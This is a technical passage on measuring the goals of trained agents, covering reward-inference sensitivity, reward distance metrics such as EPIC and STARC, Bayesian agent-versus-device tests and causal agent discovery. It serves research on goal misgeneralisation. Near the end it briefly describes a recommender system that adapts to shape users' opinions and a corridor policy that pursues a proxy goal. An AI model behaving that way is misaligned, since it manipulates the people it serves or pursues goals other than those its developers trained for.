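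Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, analysed such errors in general. They measured the difference between the assumed planner and the real one by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ more. They proved that if actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small divergence can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. To prove this, they constructed a hypothetical person whose behaviour departs from the assumed model at exactly the actions in the data.

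Real people are unlikely to err in so inconvenient a way. Under a smoothness condition, Hong and colleagues prove that the expected error stays in proportion to the divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi)\right]$$

$\theta^*$ is the true reward parameters and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones. $\pi^*$ is the real behaviour and $\tilde\pi$ the assumed behaviour. The constant $c$ is larger when action probabilities are more sensitive to changes in the reward. Roughly, the condition rules out cases where raising an option's reward makes a person who already prefers it switch to another.

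Their experiments support the more hopeful result. In three grid worlds, simulated people either undervalued the future or underestimated how often they would slip, and underestimating slips can look like having a different goal. The error in the inferred reward grew steadily with the divergence. Ten human volunteers also played Lunar Lander, a game of landing a spacecraft, and tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. As the researchers moved the assumed planner closer to a model of the volunteers' actual play, the inferred position of the landing pad became more accurate. But the researchers inferred only one number in each experiment, and the theory assumes that the data identify the reward uniquely. A developer who has to infer a whole reward function faces both the planner problem and the earlier ambiguities.

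### Measuring the difference between two rewards

Subtracting the training reward from an inferred reward is not a meaningful way to compare them, because the size of the difference doesn't show whether the two rank policies the same way. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that multiplying a reward by 1,000 changes it enormously but leaves every preference between policies unchanged. Multiplying it by 0.001 and by −0.001 gives two rewards that are almost equal numerically but rank all policies in opposite orders. Shaping can also make equivalent rewards differ numerically. With the potential used above, the original and shaped corridor rewards differ by 1.2 on a move from square 3 to square 2.

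An older method is to train a new agent on the inferred reward and watch what it does. This takes a lot of computation, and the result can be misleading. The new agent may behave badly because its own training went wrong, even if the inferred reward is correct, or behave well because the environment is too easy to expose errors in the reward. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers outcome A to B and B to C, while the learned reward ranks A first, then C, then B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, but if A becomes unavailable, it chooses C, the worst outcome.

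Gleave and colleagues proposed a direct measure, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It first replaces each reward with a standard version from which shaping has disappeared:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\,\bar m$$

Here $m(s)$ is the average reward for a move that starts in state $s$, when the action and the next state are drawn independently from chosen distributions, and $\bar m$ is the average of $m$ over all starting states. For the corridor's shaping term and a uniform distribution over squares, the move from 3 to 4 gives $0.6 - 1.17 + 0.3 + 0.27 = 0$, and every other move also gives 0. EPIC then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard versions over a sample of transitions and converts it into a distance, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. This distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, because correlation ignores units and constants, and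 1 for exactly opposite rewards.

The distance between two rewards depends heavily on the sample used to compare them. Suppose "reach the coin" and "reach the right end" each give a reward of 1 on every arrival. If the sample contains only corridors with the coin on the right, the two rewards always agree and their distance is 0. If arrivals are spread evenly over the five squares and both layouts, their correlation is 0.375 and their distance is about 0.56. The sample therefore needs to include situations where the rewards might differ.

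Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to expose this weakness. In a maze, it matched the true reward except near one remote spot, where it gave more reward than the real goal did. The EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017 when the sample came from a randomly moving agent and 0.00005 when it came from an expert, because neither was likely to go near that spot. A sample that mixed the two kinds of movement reached the spot more often, which raised the distance to 0.397. New agents trained on Mirage had an average return of about −30, compared with −5 for agents trained on the true reward.

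In the same experiments, Gleave and colleagues recovered rewards from expert behaviour using an adversarial form of inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a reward model and an imitating policy together. One version of the imitating policy earned a respectable −5.4, but a new agent trained from scratch on the recovered reward earned −27.3, even in the original maze. The reward was adequate along the paths the imitator took but misleading elsewhere. So even when the imitating policy performs well, the recovered reward can be a poor guide to what an agent would do if it pursued that reward.

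If the sample covers the relevant transitions, the EPIC distance between two rewards also limits the regret from optimising one in place of the other. Regret is the return lost by following a policy other than the best one. The limit is loose. At a discount factor of 0.9, it is at least 160 times the EPIC distance multiplied by the overall size of the reward, so only a very small distance guarantees low regret.

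Skalse and colleagues' more basic objection is that EPIC averages over all combinations of states, including impossible ones such as a jump from square 1 to square 5. Two rewards that disagree only about impossible moves will rank every policy identically, yet EPIC can assign them a nonzero distance. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) had already noted that this averaging evaluates learned rewards outside their training distribution, where their values are unreliable. It proposed a measure, DARD, that accounts for how the environment works, but Skalse and colleagues show that impossible transitions can affect DARD too.

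Their alternative is a family of distances called STARC, for Standardised Reward Comparison. One member of the family transforms each reward as follows:

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\left[R(s,a,S') - V^{\pi}(s) + \gamma V^{\pi}(S')\right]$$

$V^\pi$ is the value of each state under some fixed policy, such as one that moves at random. The expectation covers only the next states that the action can lead to. The transformation removes shaping and differences that average out, so a guaranteed reward of 1 becomes equivalent to an even chance of 0 or 2. The calculation then divides each transformed reward by its overall size and measures the distance between the results. The distance is 0 if and only if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

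STARC distances give both upper and lower bounds on regret. A small distance guarantees that optimising one reward loses little under the other, and a large distance guarantees that some change of policy that counts as an improvement under one reward causes a large loss under the other. Skalse and colleagues tested this on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation with actual regret was 0.856 for a STARC distance, against 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD. In larger environments, the distances must be estimated from samples, and the estimates can be quite inaccurate. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance between a reward and its shaped version was 0.90, when it should have been 0. The estimates still ranked the rewards correctly, with the exact opposite of the true reward furthest away at 1.71.

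Computing a STARC distance requires knowing, or at least sampling, how the environment responds to actions, and the result applies to that environment. EPIC is designed for comparisons that hold across environments, so it may suit a developer who doesn't yet know where the agent will work. Both measures ignore differences in shaping and units, which inverse reinforcement learning can't recover either. Neither corrects errors in the inferred reward caused by unseen situations or a wrong assumption about how the agent plans. If the inferred reward contains such errors, its distance from the training reward will be misleading, however precisely it is calculated.

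Regret can also measure the gap directly, without an inferred reward. For a policy $\pi$ and the training reward $R$, it is the difference between the best possible return and the return that the policy earns:

$$\text{Reg}(\pi, R) = V^*_R - V^\pi_R$$

The agent that always moves right has a regret of 0 in the training layout and 0.9 in the test layout. It earns 0 in the test layout, which is the lowest possible return, so no policy could have a larger regret there. If half of all corridors had the coin on the left, the agent's average regret would be 0.45.

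Calculating regret requires knowing the best possible return, which is easy to find in a corridor but usually unknown in a complex environment. Developers can estimate it by training a fresh agent in the new conditions, but if that agent performs poorly, the regret will look too small. Regret also doesn't show why the return was lost. An agent that shuttles forever between squares 3 and 4 has the same regret of 0.9 in the test layout as one that walks straight to the right end. The shuttling agent also has a regret of 0.9 in the training layout, which suggests that it never learned the task, whereas the other agent learned something that worked until the coin moved.

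## Deciding between agent and device from behaviour

A goal and a plain rule can describe the same behaviour equally well, as they did for the corridor policy. Before comparing an apparent goal with the training reward, it helps to check that a goal explains the behaviour better than a rule. A 2018 DeepMind paper shows how to calculate this from behaviour alone, using an idea from the philosophy of mind.

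### Dennett's stances

In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes three strategies for predicting a system's behaviour. From the physical stance, an observer works out what the system consists of and applies the laws of physics. From the design stance, the observer ignores the system's physical makeup and assumes it will behave as designed, as people do when they trust an alarm clock to ring at the set time. From the intentional stance, the observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, and predicts that it will act on them.

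The intentional stance works well on a chess-playing computer. A typical position allows many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen have any merit. An opponent who assumes the computer is trying to win can ignore the rest without knowing anything about its program.

Dennett argues that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and extensively really does have beliefs and desires, and that nothing more is required. He considers the objection that everything would then qualify. One could treat a lectern as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and so correctly predict that it will stay put. He replies that the intentional stance adds no predictive power here, because the observer already knew the lectern would stay put and chose the beliefs and desires to fit.

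Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, connects prediction with the length of descriptions. Sending a picture of 900 black or white dots one dot at a time takes 900 bits. If the dots form regular bars with a few misprints, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list. Two patterns in the same data can both be real. One observer may use a simple description and accept many errors, while another uses a complicated one and makes fewer, and both may predict far better than chance.

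In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018) compare the stances by calculation, leaving out the design stance. They call a system a device when they describe it directly by its mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent when they describe it by the function it optimises. Every system can be described both ways, and their method compares how well the two types of description account for what the system did.

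Dennett's examples of a falling stone and a thermostat illustrate how to decide between agent and device. Saying that the stone "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola rather than some other path, whereas Newtonian physics predicts the parabola directly. The thermostat is a borderline case because the device description, "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating", is about as simple as the agent description, "keep the temperature close to the setting".

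Orseau and colleagues use the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as their example of a game-playing computer. This network can propose a move from the board position without searching ahead, and it still plays at a high level. Its mechanical description is mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words. A system can therefore be an agent in this sense without any internal search. However, an observer has to know which Go moves are good to predict the network's moves from the short description.

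### Calculating the probability of an agent

The observer needs a record of the system's inputs $x$ and outputs $y$, and starts with a set of possible devices. Each device $d$ gives a probability for every next output and has a prior weight $w_d$. The device mixture is the weighted average of the probabilities that they give to the whole record:

$$M_d = \sum_d w_d\, P(y \mid x, d)$$

In the paper's experiments, the system is a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a maze containing four coloured balloons. A device there reacts to a context, which consists of its last move and whatever is in the cell ahead: a wall, nothing, or one of the balloons. This makes 24 contexts and about $10^{14}$ ways of assigning a fixed move to each. Because a device may also behave erratically, Orseau and colleagues average over all possible action probabilities in each context, which leads to a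 simple formula:

$$M_d = \prod_c \frac{(A-1)!\,\prod_i T_{c,i}!}{(T_c + A - 1)!}$$

$A$ is the number of actions, $T_c$ is the number of times context $c$ came up, and $T_{c,i}$ is the number of those times the system took action $i$. The formula amounts to learning by counting. With four actions, the first action taken in a context has probability 1/4. If the system keeps taking the same action in that context, the second occurrence has probability 2/5, the third has 3/6, and so on.

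For the agent mixture, the observer lists possible goals and works out the best action in every situation for each goal. An agent takes a best action with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and some other action with probability $\varepsilon$. Since the error rate $\varepsilon$ is unknown, the observer averages over all values from 0 to 1. If there is always a single best action for goal $u$, and the system took it $k$ times in $T$ moves, the probability of the record under that goal is

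$$\pi_u = \frac{1}{(A-1)^{T-k}} \cdot \frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{k}}$$

The agent mixture $M_g$ is the weighted average of these probabilities over all the goals. In the experiments, the goals were the four balloons, with equal weights. Finally, the observer gives the two mixtures equal prior probabilities, assumes that nothing else could have produced the record, and applies Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

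In the corridor, the result depends heavily on which goals and devices the observer lists. Suppose that the possible goals are the left end and the right end, and that devices have only one context, so they can't react to their position or to the coin. After $n$ moves to the right, the device mixture gives $n!/(n+1)!$, which is $1/(n+1)$. The right-end goal gives the same value, because every move was the best one. So does the left-end goal, because the average over error rates includes the perverse planner that Armstrong and Mindermann warned about, an agent that wants to go left but errs on every move. The agent and device mixtures therefore both equal $1/(n+1)$, and the posterior stays at 1/2 however long the observer watches.

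Suppose instead that the observer lets devices react to the square they are on. In five runs of the corridor, the policy moves right five times from square 3 and five times from square 4. The device mixture now assigns this behaviour a probability of $1/6 \times 1/6 = 1/36$, the agent mixture still assigns it 1/11, and the posterior for an agent is 0.77. After 50 runs it is 0.96. The policy hasn't changed, and a single rule still describes it. It looks more like an agent only because these devices have to learn the rule separately for each square, while the agent description includes a map of the corridor without a penalty.

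With four actions, the number of goals matters too. Ten identical moves in a single context have a probability of $3!\,10!/13!$, or 1/286, under the device mixture. Suppose the observer considers four goals, and the repeated move is always best for one of them and always wrong for the other three. The goal that fits has a weight of 1/4 and gives the record a probability of 1/11. The other three contribute about a millionth, so the agent mixture gives about 1/44 and the posterior for an agent is 0.87. If the observer considers forty goals and only one fits, the agent mixture gives about 1/440 and the posterior for an agent falls to 0.39, so the same ten moves are now more likely to have come from a device.

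Each goal added to the list reduces the weight of the others. This penalty is a fixed factor, so a longer record can overcome it. With forty goals, the two descriptions are equally probable after 13 identical moves, and after 30 the posterior for an agent is 0.81. Leaving the agent's actual goal off the list is a more lasting problem, because the observer may then mistake the agent for a device, or think it is clumsily pursuing some other goal, no matter how long the record is.

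The choice of devices matters just as much. Repeating one move is about the simplest thing a device can do, yet with four goals the calculation favours an agent. This is because the device mixture spreads its weight over every combination of action probabilities, without favouring devices that stick to one move. If the mixture consisted of four such devices, one per move, with the same unknown error rate as the agents, it would also give about 1/44, and the posterior would be 1/2.

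### Priors over all possible programs

An observer could include every device that a computer program can describe, instead of choosing devices by hand. The Solomonoff prior gives a program of $\ell$ bits a weight of $2^{-\ell}$. If a 100-bit program describes the system correctly, the weighted mixture of all the programs gives the record at least $2^{-100}$ times the probability that this program gives it. That factor doesn't shrink as the record grows, so the mixture soon predicts almost as well as the correct program.

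The programs include a planner that takes a goal and computes the best actions. Every agent therefore also appears among the devices, as the planner combined with the agent's goal, and describing it this way takes only the extra bits needed for the planner. However the system behaves, the odds in favour of an agent cannot exceed a limit set by the planner's length.

Orseau and colleagues suggest the speed prior as an alternative. It also takes into account how long a program needs to compute its outputs, which lowers the prior probability of a device that plans internally. But this creates the opposite problem, because the observer doesn't count the computation needed for planning in agent descriptions, where the best actions are found with the Bellman equation, the standard recursive formula for the value of an action. If any device can also be represented as an agent, then almost everything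 may look like an agent.

They therefore propose penalising agents, for example by giving a goal of $\ell$ bits a weight of $2^{-2\ell}$ instead of $2^{-\ell}$. This would lower the weight of a 10-bit goal from about one in a thousand to about one in a million. They don't derive the factor of two in the exponent, and their experiments use neither of the universal priors. The penalty counteracts a known bias, but it may be too strong or too weak.

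### Trajectories in a gridworld

An experimenter could steer the triangle along any path, and the program then compared the two descriptions. The results are negative log likelihoods, $-\ln M_d$ and $-\ln M_g$. A lower number means a better prediction, and a description whose number is lower by 1 is about 2.7 times as probable as the other.

| Path | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
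| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent |
| Turning at every wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | device |
| Towards the magenta balloon, then to the green one | 64.49 | 30.30 | agent |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | device |

The direct route favours an agent by odds of about 940 to 1. The device description still predicts it fairly well, since a simple set of reactions produces most of the same moves. The slow route favours an agent even more strongly, although the behaviour is much less efficient. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon is hard to reach, which makes up for the detours. But neither description predicts the slow route well. Guessing each of the 66 moves at random would score 91.5, not far above the 83.53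 for a device or the 72.04 for an agent. The method only compares the two descriptions, so an observer has to check separately whether either one predicts the behaviour well.

The paper's figures for the wall-following path are inconsistent. With equal priors and a lead this large, the negative logarithm of the agent's posterior should equal the difference between the two scores, $45.55 - 20.09 = 25.46$, but the printed value is 17.24, so at least one of the three numbers is wrong. The result still favours a device, with odds of about 30 million to 1 by the printed figure and over 100 billion to 1 by the recalculated one. The circling path has a smaller mismatch, with a printed value of 19.40 and a difference of 19.47. The figures for the other four paths are consistent.

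Orseau and colleagues remark that one might want to say the wall-following system "wants to avoid walls", but that it no longer seems like an agent once someone states the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right". Their calculation doesn't compare these two descriptions, because avoiding walls was not among the goals they included. It shows only that a reactive rule explains the path better than a desire for one of the four balloons.

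The classification of the path that changes direction depends even more heavily on whether the observer allows agents to change their goals. People often change their minds halfway, so Orseau and colleagues added a version of the agent mixture in which the goal can switch at step $t$ with probability $1/(t+1)$. If no switch occurs, this adds at most $\ln(t+1)$ to the agent description's score, which is small. The agent description scores 30.30 with switching and easily beats the device, but scores 92.14 without it and loses by almost 28. The same path is therefore overwhelming evidence for an agent or for a device, depending on that assumption.

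Random movement is hard to predict under any description. Guessing would score 138.6 over 100 steps, and both mixtures do slightly worse because they assign some probability to patterns that aren't there. The device has the higher posterior, 0.92. An observer who looked only at that figure might wrongly conclude that the system follows a rule.

These experiments show how the formulas behave, but they don't include an independent standard for what counts as an agent. Orseau and colleagues say that comparing the results with human judgements would be informative. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) point out that the method has only been tried in small gridworlds, and they propose one that is easier to compute. It measures how many times more likely a policy is to arise from picking a random reward function and solving for a near-optimal policy than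 from picking a policy at random. A trained classifier estimates this ratio.

Xu and Rivera tried this on 10,000 randomly generated decision problems, each with ten states and four actions. The most useful clue was whether a policy chose actions that left it stuck in the same state. Policies the classifier rated as goal-directed did this less often and kept more states within reach. The method doesn't require researchers to list goals by hand, but they must still choose a distribution over reward functions. A randomly chosen policy is also a poor model of a device, because most devices people care about, such as thermostats, follow simple rules.

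### How much the verdict depends on the observer

Orseau and colleagues accept that their answer is relative to the observer. They describe the posterior as a subjective probability that takes into account the observer's biases and background knowledge. A critic could object that agency then exists only in the observer's judgement.

Dennett had already discussed the philosopher Robert Nozick's version of this objection. Nozick imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict every movement of every particle on Wall Street. They would not need to attribute beliefs to people, just as an engineer does not need to attribute them to a thermostat. Dennett replies that they would still miss something real, which is that countless different finger movements and vibrations of the vocal cords would have placed the same order for 500 shares of General Motors and had the same effect on the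 market. An observer can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it predicts is an objective fact.

The same reply works for the calculation, up to a point. In the example with ten identical moves, the observer with four goals gave the record about 4.5 times as much probability as the observer with forty goals, counting both mixtures. Anybody can check this, so observers can be compared by their predictions. The comparison is fair only if they fix their lists of goals in advance, because choosing a goal to match moves already seen is the same as attributing a desire to the lectern.

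Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that the dependence goes deeper than the choice of goals. They start from a common account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to them. Someone who wants to apply this account has to make a decision about each of the four:

- where the system ends and its environment begins, since one could count a whole neural network as the agent or only its last few layers;
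- which causal variables to use when asking where an action came from;
- what makes a goal meaningful, given that even a broken thermostat that always outputs 20° could have the goal of setting the room to 20°;
- which changes in behaviour count as adaptation, since a fixed policy responds to its inputs but always gives the same response to the same input.

Abel and colleagues call such a set of decisions a reference frame and conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to one. Orseau and colleagues avoid the question of the boundary by assuming a clearly identified system with known inputs and outputs. That assumption is reasonable for a triangle in a maze, but less so for a trained model that runs inside a larger program with its own memory and tools, where the choice between agent and device could depend on where the boundary is drawn.

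Abel and colleagues argue philosophically, and leave an exact definition of frames and a formal proof to later work. They also leave open how to choose a frame, though they suggest that predictive or explanatory power, as in Dennett's stance, could be a criterion. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that frame-dependence makes agency a property of perspective and not of the system. It instead proposes examining how a system processes information, and reserves agency for the highest of three classes of processing. The objection may be too broad, because speed is also relative to a frame of reference, and people who agree on the frame can still measure it objectively.

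*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) poses a more specific challenge by showing that an observer can interpret any deterministic policy as the only optimal one for some combination of goal and beliefs. The paper represents this combination as an imagined environment with a success signal, where the agent tries to make success as probable as possible. The beliefs attributed to the agent need not be true. The formal treatment is in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025).

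The construction is almost trivial. An observer can interpret a policy that always moves right by attributing to it the belief that a single step left would permanently rule out success. Any deterministic policy can be interpreted in this way, so being optimal for some goal does not set an agent's behaviour apart. McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and cite Orseau and colleagues' method as one that would have to overcome it.

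The method partly answers this challenge, because its result depends on how much prior weight the fitting goals have, not just on whether one exists. In the gridworld, the observer knows the environment and considers only four balloons as possible goals, so goals tailored to the observed behaviour have no weight. A prior over all programs would give them some, but a goal that spells out an entire policy takes about as many bits as the policy itself, so it has no advantage over describing the system as a device. The challenge is serious mainly when planning isn't counted as part of an agent's complexity. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't yet provide a way to tell which interpretations are better, and they suspect that the answer lies in limits on an agent's memory and computation.

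Other work examines a system's internal states. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (2021), Virgo, Biehl and McGregor treat a system as a reasoner if one can assign a probability distribution to each of its physical states so that the distributions change as a rational observer's beliefs would. Such a system need not act. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), by Biehl and Virgo, adds goals. A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent has only partial information about the state of the world. Biehl and Virgo count a system paired with such a problem as an agent if the system's internal dynamics are consistent with solving the problem.

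This replaces a comparison of predictions with a check for consistency, which an observer can't carry out from behaviour alone. The check doesn't give a unique answer either. McGregor and colleagues report that the conditions for consistently interpreting a system as a Bayesian reasoner are relatively weak, and that a system with one such interpretation has several.

### Too little behaviour and accidental optimality

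*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), another DeepMind paper, interprets the approach as a test of how far an objective can compress a system's behaviour, and raises two objections to it. One is that some systems do too little to be compressed. An agent's single choice between two options takes one bit to describe, and no goal can make that description shorter.

In the corridor example, a first move with two possible actions has probability 1/2 under both mixtures, so the posterior stays at 1/2. This result is correct, because the move gives no evidence either way, but it shows a limit on what the method can detect. Repeating the choice doesn't always help, as the corridor agent's endless moves to the right show.

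Varied situations give more evidence, but not necessarily evidence of the right thing. In a simplified version of an example from Kenton and colleagues, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares, sees cheese on the left or right, and always goes to it. Over ten trials, five with the cheese on each side, this behaviour has a probability of 1/36 under a device that reacts to the cheese's position, and 1/11 under the agent mixture if the possible goals are getting the cheese and avoiding it. The posterior for an agent is 0.77, the same as for the corridor policy when devices could react to their square, even though the mouse follows its supposed goal from side to side and the corridor policy never changes its move.

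*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) develops a related measure that makes the limit on small problems explicit. Its score is how much better one can predict a system by assuming that it optimises a given utility function, with whatever degree of competence fits best, than by guessing at random. If a mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best such prediction has an average log probability of −0.50 and random guessing has −0.69, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, which is the highest possible score for a single choice between two options. Larger decision problems allow higher scores because they give more chances to observe evidence of a goal.

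MacDermott and colleagues measure how unlikely it is that a system's performance on a task is an accident. Their measure doesn't distinguish agents from devices in Orseau and colleagues' sense, because the baseline is random choice and not a mixture of rules. The corridor policy gets the maximum score for the goal of reaching the right end, even though a one-line rule predicts it just as well. A system that does as badly as possible also gets the same score as one that does as well as possible, unless one adds a minus sign for results worse than chance, as MacDermott and colleagues mention.

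Kenton and colleagues also argue that a method which considers only what a system actually does could mistake an accidental effect for agency. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is optimal for reducing the flow of water, but nobody would call it an agent.

Whether it would make this mistake depends on the device mixture. The rock only stays where it is, so a mixture that favours short programs would describe it in a few bits and leave little for a goal to explain. The counting formula from the gridworld experiments is more prone to the mistake, as its posterior of 0.87 for ten identical moves suggests. The rock example also doesn't generalise well to complicated behaviour. A system that reaches its target from many starting points and around many obstacles is very unlikely to do so by luck, and a longer record of such behaviour makes luck even less likely.

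A system can also succeed without being lucky or pursuing a goal, because training can select a mapping from inputs to outputs that wins games, and the mapping may then stay fixed. AlphaGo's policy network is an agent by Orseau and colleagues' standard because the goal of winning describes its moves concisely. Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt if their actions influenced the world differently, so they would not count most trained policies as agents once training has stopped. The two groups agree about what such a network does, but disagree about whether a system should be called an agent because a goal predicts its behaviour concisely or because it would adapt to a changed world.

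Predictions about AI systems often have to hold in a changed world. A commenter on *Grokking the intentional stance*, a forum post that explains Dennett's idea for AI safety researchers, notes that people have never observed a system in circumstances that involved human extinction. The intentional stance may have predicted a system's behaviour well in every circumstance observed so far and still fail in new ones. The commenter concludes that arguments about AI risk also need other support, such as details of the mechanism or of the learning system's inductive bias. In the corridor, the rule "output *right*" and the goal "reach the right end" predict different moves only if somebody changes what the actions do, for instance by swapping the controls so that the action *right* moves the agent left.

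## Testing whether behaviour responds to its consequences

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects, and swapping the corridor's controls is one way to apply this definition. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit meets the definition, because it would choose another price if it learnt that customers had become more sensitive to cost. The rock in the pipe does not, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

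Orseau and colleagues' calculation needs only a record of what a system did, but the causal definition requires an experiment in which someone changes what the system's actions lead to and checks whether its behaviour changes too.

### A mouse on slippery ice

Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but there is ice on the floor, so it goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1, and the mouse cannot see which. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

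$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

If the mouse chooses left, it has a 30% chance of getting the cheese, so a mouse that wants cheese goes right. If the experimenter reverses the odds so that the cheese is usually on the left, choosing left succeeds 70% of the time, and a mouse that learns of the change will switch. It will also switch if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. If the odds and the ice both change, right is the better choice again.

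The mouse can adapt only if it has a way to learn about the change. Kenton and colleagues distinguish two kinds of variable. Object-level variables describe what happens in a single trial, such as the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism variable that determines how it comes about. These are, respectively, the mouse's decision rule, the slip probability and the odds on the cheese. If the mouse repeats the task many times, an intervention on a mechanism applies to every trial, so the mouse can learn from the early ones. An object-level intervention affects one trial after learning has settled, as when someone picks up the mouse and puts it on the left square. A mouse that learns only from previous trials cannot adjust to that. Moving the corridor's coin after training also comes too late for any learning.

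To discover agents, the experimenter starts with a list of variables and doesn't label any of them as a decision or a goal. For each pair, the experimenter holds everything else fixed, varies one variable, and draws an arrow if the other responds. The mouse's decision rule responds to both the slip probability and the odds on the cheese, so it receives an arrow from each. Two more experiments show which arrow comes from something the mouse values for its own sake:

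- The experimenter hands out cheese at random, wherever the mouse is standing. The decision rule stops responding to the slip probability, so the mouse's position mattered only as a means. Getting the cheese has no later effects in this model that anyone could remove, and the rule goes on responding to the odds on the cheese in the original set-up.
- The experimenter makes the mouse land on a random square, whatever it chooses. The rule stops responding to the odds on the cheese, so it was responding because of what the choice could bring about.

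An arrow that passes both checks is called a terminal edge. It runs from one variable's mechanism to another's, and the algorithm labels the first variable a utility and the second a decision. Here the mouse's choice is a decision, getting the cheese is a utility, and the mouse's position is neither.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the correct structure under certain assumptions. Among other things, agents must respond optimally to every change in the mechanisms and always break ties the same way, and the experimenter must be able to set any mechanism at will. A clumsy agent may have a goal and still fail to adapt. Inverse reinforcement learning has a similar weakness, since it must assume something about the agent's competence.

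The procedure can also go wrong when several agents interact. For example, if a human and a robot share one utility, the procedure attributes all their decisions to a single agent. The results also depend on which variables the experimenter includes. If the experimenter leaves out the cheese, the algorithm will label the mouse's position as its utility. Similarly, someone who studied the agent's training in the corridor without recording the coin could easily conclude that the goal was to reach the right-hand end.

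### Thermostats, frozen policies and the processes that made them

A thermostat fails the causal test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat is an agent only together with the process that created it.

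Kenton and colleagues also conclude that in reinforcement learning, the training process counts as an agent but the frozen policy generally does not, because most trained policies would act differently only if somebody retrained them in a changed environment. The researchers think the analysis should often include the process that created an agent, since simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from it.

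Suppose developers swap the corridor's left and right controls after training. The policy still outputs *right*, which now takes the agent to the left wall. A policy that had learned to output the coin's direction, wherever the coin was, would also fail, because it would now walk away from the coin. The failure therefore doesn't depend on the coin having stayed in one place during training.

If the developers instead train a new policy with the controls swapped from the start, it will learn to output *left* and reach the coin. So the policy together with its training process does respond to consequences. To find out what this larger system pursues, the developers can put the coin on the left throughout training and keep the reward function the same. The resulting policy will go left, so the larger system's utility is reaching the coin, which is what earns reward in training, and not reaching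 the right end.

This makes it hard to use the test to measure a reward-result gap. If the system under test includes training, and training works, the test recovers the training reward, so no gap appears. If the system is only the deployed policy, the test usually finds no decision and no utility, so there is nothing to compare with the training reward, even though the policy still walks away from a coin on the left.

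"Reach the right end" is still a useful summary of what the deployed policy does while the controls work normally. The failed test shows that the summary is unreliable once the actions have different effects. A developer can use the apparent goal to predict where the agent will go in another corridor of the same kind, but needs evidence of adaptation to predict whether it would find a way round a new obstacle.

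Leaving out the training process can also hide a danger. Kenton and colleagues discuss a recommender system that chooses content to maximise clicks, as predicted by a model of the user. Earlier researchers had judged this design safe because they thought it had no incentive to change the user's opinions. But developers usually fit the user model to past clicks, so if people started to respond differently to the content they saw, the predictions would change, and so would the recommendations. The system as a whole, unlike a single frozen version of it, adapts to the way it influences people. Kenton and colleagues interpret this adaptation as goal-directed influence.

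### Adapting without retraining

An agent's behaviour can change even when its parameters are frozen. Many networks have a memory, and language models can change what they do in response to earlier parts of a conversation. Suppose a corridor agent remembers previous runs and its training included both normal and swapped controls. After one run in which it moved the wrong way, it could start pressing the other button. It would have learned from one trial to the next, as the mouse does, without any change to its parameters.

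Kenton and colleagues say that a learned policy "in general" fails their test, which leaves room for exceptions. The agent with a memory should be one, at least for changes it can detect, if the experimenter counts its decision rule as the rule it follows within a single run, since that rule changes from one run to the next. It should fail if the experimenter instead counts the complete rule that turns its whole history into an action, because that rule never changes.

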